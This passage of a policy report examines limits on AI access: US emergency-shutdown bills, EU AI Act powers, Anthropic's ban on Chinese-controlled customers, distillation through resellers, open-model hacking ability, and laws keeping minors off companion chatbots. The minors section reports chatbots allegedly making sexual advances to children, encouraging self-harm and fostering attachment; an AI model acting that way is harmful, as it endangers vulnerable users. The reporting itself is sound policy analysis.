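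The descriptions of this bill differ on how soon the Secretary could act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which could include one that has not yet caused any. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* says the power arises after a "covered incident". It also says a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, the Secretary would have to answer within five days, and the company could seek court review within 60 days.

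One of the listed powers is to make a company suspend accounts, which is the closest either bill comes to limiting particular customers' access. If a criminal group were using a hosted model to attack hospitals, the Secretary could make the company suspend the group's accounts without affecting other customers. The limit would depend on what the users had done, regardless of their nationality.

### The European power and a proposed American ban

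The European Union already has such a law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it, if the Commission considers this "necessary and appropriate", which is a loose standard. Its staff may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

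The AI Act also calls the Commission's demand a request, but it states the penalty for refusing. OpenAI had no comparable way to find out in June what would happen if it refused. Under the Act, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

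| | June order and framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified threshold for hacking ability | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident, on PolicyRisk's reading | A measure that the Commission considers necessary and appropriate |
| Who decides | The NSA director sets the threshold; several officials review the model | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The European Commission |
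| Time limits | Up to 30 days for government access; no limit on the partner stage | About 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 for a final one, renewable | Five days to answer a request for reconsideration | No fixed end date for a restriction |
| Disclosure | The government keeps the framework private | Congress receives each order | The company notifies affected users where practicable | The provider receives the reasons |
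| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable right | A hearing, then two levels of federal court | Reconsideration, then a court | The EU courts |

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader approach, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the bill would ban systems based on what they can do, officials would not choose between customers and would have little opportunity for favouritism. But everyone would lose access to a prohibited model, including a hospital, however well it protected the model from theft. Justifying such a ban would require evidence that the system is too dangerous for anyone to have, which is far more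 than the government offered about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

### The bills applied to June 2026

The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily have shortened the shutdown of Fable 5. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, within the 45 that the bill allows for a provisional order. But the bill would have required the Secretary to show an imminent catastrophic risk, which is harder than showing that a model might reach a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, and members of Congress would have received the order without having to write to Lutnick.

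According to Trahan's office, the emergency section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". Because that wording covers only those grounds, a future secretary could base an order on export law, as Lutnick did in June, and argue that the bill's safeguards did not apply. The Center for American Progress wants court review and disclosure "regardless of the authority used", which would close this gap. It also suggests that Congress might have power to override an order.

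If the AI Kill Switch Act had applied and Anthropic had asked for reconsideration by June 14, the Secretary would have had to answer by about June 19, a week before the government began to restore Mythos 5. But the Secretary might not have had a covered incident to act on, because nobody has shown that the weakness in Fable 5 had led to any real attack.

Neither bill clearly covers the GPT-5.6 preview, because the government presented its limit as a request, so OpenAI would have had no order to challenge. A formal emergency power could also make an official's informal requests more persuasive, since the developer would know what might follow a refusal. To prevent that, a statute would have to cover requests as well as orders, for example by requiring officials to put requests in writing and report them to Congress.

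Both bills give the right of appeal to the company that supplies the model. Under either bill, a customer such as Legion LegalTech would probably still depend on its provider's willingness to challenge an order, and a hospital that failed to get onto the trusted partner list would have no order to appeal.

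## Bans on Chinese-controlled customers in a market with downloadable models

Anthropic was refusing customers by country well before the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5. Its terms of service prohibited use of its products in China, and in September 2025, without any government order, it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies everywhere. Strong open-weight models from Chinese developers weaken such a ban, because a company that Anthropic turns away can download one instead.

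### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's earlier terms barred companies in China from buying access to Claude, its family of models, but some Chinese companies got it through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places where Anthropic does not sell, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The rule applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

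A Singapore software firm with a 60 per cent Chinese corporate shareholder is therefore barred. If the shareholder holds 40 per cent, the firm passes the numerical test but might still fail the general one, for example if that shareholder appoints most of the board. If a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a Dutch holding company that owns 60 per cent of the Singapore firm, multiplying the two stakes gives 36 per cent, which is under the limit, but the Beijing company still controls the firm through the Dutch one. Anthropic did not explain how it counts indirect stakes, though its emphasis on control suggests that it would refuse such a firm.

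The numerical test applies to a company's corporate owners, not to the nationality of its staff. A British company with Chinese engineers can still use Claude, so the rule is much narrower than the June 2026 order, which used each person's nationality as a proxy for danger.

Anthropic gave several reasons for its ban. Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. Subsidiaries could use Claude to build things that end up serving the Chinese military. They could also use it to improve their own AI models and to compete with technology companies from the United States and its allies. The first two reasons concern harm to third parties, but the last is about protecting companies, including Anthropic, from commercial competition.

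An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce the company's revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). That makes pure self-interest a less likely motive, although a company might accept such a loss to slow down its rivals.

Anthropic has since used similar reasoning in its cybersecurity scheme, but there it reviews applicants one at a time.

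### Other country rules

OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, which encouraged Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers connecting from countries it did not support. Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

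China restricts foreign models too. Since August 2023 it has required AI services that generate text or images for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The rules do not apply to companies that use a model only internally. Anthropic would therefore need Beijing's cooperation to sell a chatbot to the public in Shanghai, so the people who lost most from the 2025 rule were probably at Chinese-owned businesses abroad.

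In October 2026 China also proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

### The abandoned US licence for weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. It is best known for limits on exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate of the operations in training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which a model learns. A model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens:

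6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

The Commerce Department largely exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, provided that their ultimate parent company was also based in one of those countries. Eight months later, Anthropic adopted a rule that also considered a company's owner as well as its location.

The licence requirement did not apply to published model weights, because Commerce officials judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little if anyone could download a better one. As open-weight models improved, the requirement would have covered fewer closed models.

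On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Officials argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended friendly countries by placing them in a second tier.

The rule would not have replaced Anthropic's, because it covered copies of the weights, which customers who use a hosted model never receive. It left providers to decide whether to refuse Chinese-owned firms.

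### Distillation and resold access

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer benefit from a model whose weights it cannot get. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A team can reuse such a dataset indefinitely, so closing its account afterwards achieves little.

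On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they described distillation as the core of how these companies develop AI and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlights their criticism of DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost, which they said left out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

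If the agencies are right, country bans did not keep these companies out. Some used grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", which pass on customers' requests and hide their origin. Others saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their developers. An effective ban would raise the price of access for the companies it excludes, but some of these may have paid less than a legitimate customer who pays per request.

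Some of the agencies' dates are hard to reconcile. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used several models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models.

They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which it released on July 16, 2026. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days by then, three before the June export order and the rest after Anthropic restored it. Moonshot could have collected many of the model's answers in that time but would have had to train on them very quickly, so either the data played a small part or even brief access is enough to be useful.

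A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the six companies did not immediately respond. NDTV reports that Chinese officials had already discussed the issue with the US Commerce Department in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

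Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Enforcing the bans properly could slow Chinese developers considerably if the official is right, but they would keep much of their pace without answers from American models if the other two are right.

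Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their terms of service, but a contract is a weak remedy against a company in Beijing that opened an account under a false name. The agencies advised American providers to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. This could hurt honest customers, because a firm wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it and so would have no reason to complain.

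### The gap between open and closed models

The value of excluding a customer depends on what the customer can use instead. Several groups have estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and their estimates range from about two to ten months.

These studies measured different things. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks of various abilities and separated those with public test questions from those with private ones. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields, according to Signal and Syntax. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's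 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared open and closed models using a general index of ability. For each open model, he took the date its weights came out and found the earliest public closed model that scored at least as high.

| Estimate | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
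| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| AISI, on hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 2 to 6 months for most models; 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to doubt the smallest figures, since developers can train models to do well on public test questions. Mozilla also campaigns for open models. Raschka compared open models only with publicly available closed models, excluding models such as Mythos, which Anthropic sells only to vetted customers.

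The gap in hacking ability is probably longer than the gap in general ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that it grows somewhat on long, multi-step attacks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but a joint government test of Kimi K3 in July supports the point. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

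However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching, so a real company would be harder to attack.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and adding AISI's gap of four to seven months gives a rough estimate of August to November for a downloadable equivalent. The gap may be wider for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. But the Chinese government need not wait for a public release, because a Chinese developer may have stronger unpublished models.

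### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, could not control who had its next model, so it tried to limit what people could do with it. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It published the weights in November.

During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both from the released version's training but kept ordinary coding tasks, according to akmaier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

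Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The model received the source code, a hint and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent and the older K3 33.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

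Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but Moonshot gave up fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the fuller training had added, so the model it released was still far better at hacking than K3. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further and may recover some of the lost skill. Moonshot's precaution limits what people who download the model can do with it, but a Chinese agency could still ask the company for the more capable version, which was trained in Beijing.

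Moonshot said its principle was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, it could release a very dangerous model as long as a competitor had already sold a more dangerous one. Even so, few developers have published results comparing the same model with and without such material, and akmaier suggests that others could do the same.

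### The substitute argument

A limit on access seems pointless if the people it excludes can get an equivalent model elsewhere. The Commerce Department accepted this reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The same reasoning applies to Moonshot, because an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash instead. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same hacking test.

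The argument depends on how well the substitute performs the dangerous task. In July 2026 a hacker limited to K3 was much worse off than one with the best American model, although K3 was competitive at ordinary programming. The rise from 33.3 to 81 per cent suggests that K3.1 Pro removed much of that disadvantage within about three months, but Moonshot's own test is weaker evidence than a repeat of the government test would be.

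A substitute also has to be practical to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration that Mozilla lists needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Those requirements might stop a small criminal group, or force it to rent computing power from a company that could refuse its business. They would not stop a large Chinese company or a state agency, the customers Anthropic is most worried about.

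When excluded customers have a good substitute, a ban protects other people less but also does less harm to those customers. A Chinese-owned accounting firm in Singapore, for example, can summarise contracts with Qwen and may hardly miss Claude. The existence of a substitute therefore does not by itself prove that the ban does more harm than good.

Governments could try to restrict the substitute models instead. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed an open letter against restrictions on open models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Such a ban would not stop a hacker in China from using Kimi, and it would take a useful tool from American defenders. When Hugging Face came under attack, safeguards on closed models blocked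 its requests for help, so it defended itself with Z.AI's open model GLM.

### The value of a delay

Ee and Kraprayoon's comparison of access limits to a pandemic lockdown suggests that even if a downloadable substitute will eventually arrive, defenders can still use the months before it does. AISI has warned that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves them less time, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

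The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and each month defenders repair a fixed share of those that remain. The table gives the number still unrepaired when attackers get an equivalent model.

| Head start | Defenders repair 10 per cent a month | Defenders repair 30 per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 810 | 490 |
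| 4 months | 656 | 240 |
| 7 months | 478 | 82 |

Defenders who work three times as fast gain about as much from a two-month head start as slower defenders gain from seven months. Spending money on repairs could therefore do as much good as a much stricter limit on access. The calculation also assumes that no attacker has the closed model during the head start, so if half of them buy resold access, the delay protects only against the rest.

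A published security fix can help attackers for a while, because it reveals where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

The argument for delay supports Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start, more than it supports Anthropic's ownership rule. That rule also covers Anthropic's public models, which are generally available in supported countries and have safeguards against hacking. Excluding a Chinese-owned retailer from those models does not give hospitals more time to repair their systems.

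The rule could also slow Chinese developers indirectly, by making distillation harder. But distilled answers may not pass on much hacking skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's weak hacking results with the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable. A plausible explanation is that Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests, so its answers contain little about hacking for another model to learn from. K3.1 Pro improved after Moonshot scaled up its own training.

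Better evidence could show which of the two arguments is right. AISI or CAISI could test the leading downloadable models every month on the specific abilities that justify a limit. If one of them matched the restricted model on an ability, the substitute argument would hold for that ability and the limit should end. Until then, the case for delay would depend on how many of the flaws Glasswing partners found had been fixed on users' machines, not just reported. If that number hardly rose during the head start, the delay would be of little use.

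Investigators could also publish which models criminals used in real attacks, and whether the criminals downloaded them, bought resold access or passed a provider's checks. A ban on certain customers can help only against attackers who would otherwise have used their own accounts. For distillation, the best test would be whether Chinese developers fall further behind after American providers close a major resale route.

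### Judging a firm by its owners

Anthropic's argument about legal pressure applies even to Chinese-owned companies that have done nothing wrong. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the managers of a Singapore subsidiary may be unable to resist pressure on the parent company. This is a better reason for a ban than general suspicion of foreigners, because it identifies how the harm could happen.

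But ownership is only a rough guide to that pressure. Volvo Cars is a Swedish company, but the Chinese group Geely owns a large majority of its shares, so Anthropic's rule as written excludes it. The rule allows an American manufacturer with a big factory in Shanghai, although Chinese officials could threaten its staff and its business there. It may also allow a start-up with a 45 per cent Chinese shareholder, even if the start-up depends on that shareholder for its next round of funding.

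The rule also gives a company no way to prove that it is safe, and a company like Volvo Cars cannot easily change its main shareholder. Financial sanctions often use a similar ownership test. The US Treasury, for example, blocks a company if sanctioned people own at least half of it. But the Treasury usually sanctions a named owner for something that owner has done, and the owner can ask to come off the list.

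The Pentagon is more flexible with foreign-owned contractors that want to do classified work. It can accept them if they put American citizens with security clearances in charge of the sensitive business and limit what the foreign owner can see or decide. Few Chinese-owned companies are likely to qualify, but using Claude to write marketing copy is far less risky than classified work, and Anthropic could offer a similar arrangement. A company like Volvo could keep its accounts under the control of staff in Sweden, accept monitoring for distillation and agree to lose access if its parent company used the accounts. Anthropic would have to pay to check these arrangements, so it might reasonably offer them only to large customers at first, which would still leave a small Chinese-owned firm in Singapore without access.

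## Keeping minors off AI chatbots

Limits on children's use of chatbots are meant to protect the customer, whereas most of the limits discussed so far are meant to protect outsiders from what a customer might do with a model. They rest on defective consent and paternalism, which are weak grounds for refusing a company but much stronger grounds for refusing a 14-year-old. In 2025 and 2026, a leading chatbot company, several American states and Australia adopted such limits, and a US Senate committee approved a national ban.

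### A contract that only the child can cancel

A contract binds only people who have the legal capacity to make one. In most American states, a person under 18 can make a contract but can also cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Lawyers call such a contract voidable. The adult on the other side has no such right. If a 15-year-old takes out a yearly subscription to a chatbot, the company has to supply it, but the teenager can cancel. The main exception is for necessities such as food and medical care, for which a minor must pay a reasonable price.

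Porat and Sugarman recommend a similar remedy, a sale that the weaker party may cancel. This works well when the harm is a wasted fee, but it does little for a teenager who has become attached to a chatbot and doesn't want to cancel, and a refund cannot undo self-harm. A ban goes further than ordinary contract law by forbidding the company to make the deal at all.

A minor's limited capacity to make contracts can also matter after an injury. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot company Character.AI had pushed her family's claim into private arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. A minor who cancels a contract can argue that this also cancels the arbitration clause, but some courts let the arbitrator decide that question.

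A parent's consent does not usually make a child's contract binding. Parents can sign their own contract, and some laws require their permission for dealings with the child. Since 2000, for example, American websites have needed a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Parents generally know their child better than a company or an official does, but may know very little about the product. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His mother, Maria, said that "so many of us parents did not understand the dangers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

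### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company later that year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), her complaint alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued, including that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died in 2023. Some accused the company of giving their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm.

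Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five of the cases. No court has found that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, and the settlements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The families may therefore face the problem Shavell described, in which the injurer cannot pay.

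By then, Character.AI had shut minors out of its main product. It announced on October 29, 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, though they could still make stories and videos with the characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). No statute required the ban, but the company was under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, the company reduced teenagers' chat time in stages, starting at two hours a day, and introduced age checks that combined its own model with outside tools such as Persona.

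KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* quotes a bioethics professor at Berkeley who feared that some teenagers might harm themselves when the cut-off took away their chatbot companions. The professor asked California to warn parents. Legislators would learn a good deal about the harms and benefits of such chatbots from a study of the teenagers who lost access.

Age also affects whether a user's chats can be sold. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) describes a filing by state officials, which says that users of over 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts gave an age under 18. Some children give a false age, so the true number is probably higher. In December Character.AI chose a buyer for its platform, subject to a judge's approval, and said that the sale would not include the accounts and data of under-18s. But if a 15-year-old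 claimed to be 20 and the age check missed it, their conversations could be transferred as an adult's.

### The GUARD Act

The main proposal in Congress is the GUARD Act, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). It went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, and the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor (2025) lists no vote by the full Senate. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

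The committee's text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), would bar everyone under 18 from "AI companions". A chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also meets one of several conditions. These conditions include showing lasting affection, responding to the user's emotional disclosures, and presenting itself as a fictional character or a sentient being.

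Character.AI clearly fits this definition, but a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to classify. A teenager who asks it for help with algebra is not using a companion, but one who tells it about a painful breakup every evening might be, depending on how it replies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that important definitions were still unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. A cautious company could check everyone's age, or remove affectionate behaviour for anyone who has not proved they are an adult.

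On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Users could do this with identification, or with age information that a bank, app store or operating system had taken from identification, but not by typing in a birth date. Companies would also have to repeat the check periodically.

A parent could not give permission instead. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has introduced a rival bill based on family accounts that parents manage. Mullin (2026) objects to that approach as well in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

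The GUARD Act would put liability on whoever offers the chatbot to consumers. If a start-up built a companion app on OpenAI's model, the start-up would have to check users' ages. The US Attorney General could seek up to $250,000 for each violation. A state's attorney general could only ask a court to order the company to stop, and the bill gives families no right to sue. The bill would also make it a crime for a company to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot of any kind that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide.

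### California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, does not bar children from using companion chatbots. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). ChatGPT has many other uses, so the law probably covers it, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies with general-purpose products may remain unsure whether the law applies to them.

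SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images. But the law does not require companies to find out who is a minor, so a company that avoids asking users their age has fewer duties. An injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

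In September 2026 California replaced companies' duties to users they know are minors with a stricter statute, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains its text. Companies must either determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. By default, a child may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not keep memories between conversations, with some leeway for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or discouraging breaks.

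The age information can come from the user's device. From January 2027, operating systems in California will ask whoever sets up a phone or computer to enter the user's age, and will tell apps only which of four age brackets the user is in, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws*. An age bracket reveals far less than a passport does. But a child who uses a parent's old tablet may appear to be an adult, and the GUARD Act would not accept an age that nobody had checked against identification.

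Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its requirements start on July 1, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. SB 243's duties to users known to be minors appear to lapse on January 1. For the six months in between, California's chatbot law might therefore give a user known to be 13 little more protection than an adult.

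Prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm and their parents can sue over breaches of the main safety duties.

New York's law uses a similar method but applies more broadly. Signed on October 28, 2026, it bars chatbots from using a dozen features with minors, including flattery and claims of a personal relationship. It covers assistants such as ChatGPT, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* notes that users who have not verified their age also get the restricted version. An adult who refuses to show identification can therefore still use the assistant, but without some features.

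### Australia's codes

Australia regulates the material chatbots produce. In September 2025, its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that have applied to AI chatbots since March 2026. Any service, including a general-purpose assistant, that can produce sexually explicit material or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must keep it from under-18s. The codes still allow minors to use companion chatbots that cannot produce such material, which the GUARD Act would forbid.

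| | GUARD Act | SB 243 | Adam's Law | Australia's codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not law | In force since January 2026 | Mostly from July 2027 | In force since March 2026 |
| Rule for minors | No companions | Notices and some content limits | A restricted version | No harmful material |
| General-purpose assistants | If they behave as companions | Probably | Probably | If they can produce the material |
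| Age check | Identification, or another reliable method | None | Device signal, or child protections for all | Required where the risk is high |
| Who can act against the company | Federal and state attorneys general | Injured people | Prosecutors, harmed children and parents | The regulator, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million |

### Evidence of harm and benefit

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for safer media for children, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one regularly. About a third of those who had tried one said that talking to it was at least as satisfying as talking to friends. The survey does not show whether using AI companions makes teenagers lonelier.

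Some of the clearest evidence that chatbots can endanger minors comes from a 2025 test by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children to talk to 50 Character.AI chatbots for 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful exchanges, including sexual advances, or about one every four and a half minutes. An ordinary child would probably encounter fewer, because the researchers were looking for harmful responses and decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Even so, the test showed that the company's safeguards for minors were weak.

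Showing that chatbots cause suicides is much harder. Suppose that 2.1 million teenagers use an app and that five in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, a rate of the same order as the American one. About 105 of the app's users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. A user's suicide therefore does not by itself show that the app caused it, though a record of what the chatbot said beforehand can be strong evidence in a particular case.

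Young people also report benefits. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025. About 13 per cent had asked an AI chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93 per cent of those found the advice helpful. In 2024 Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 adult students who already used Replika, a companion app, and 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. That study had no comparison group, and neither survey checked whether the chatbot's advice was good.

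This evidence supports restrictions on particular behaviour, such as sexual role play, better than it supports a ban on companions. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, likewise prefers targeted safeguards and parental controls to bans. The best argument for a ban is that companies have not shown they can control the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind an isolated teenager is likely to have. A ban on companions would at least be easier to enforce than a ban on flattery, provided companies can tell who is a child.

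### Errors in age checks

A company can estimate a user's age from a selfie or from the way they use the product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six facial systems in 2024. On one set of photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in a test a decade earlier. The systems nearly always made larger errors with women's faces. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system, which estimates age from behaviour, had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults.

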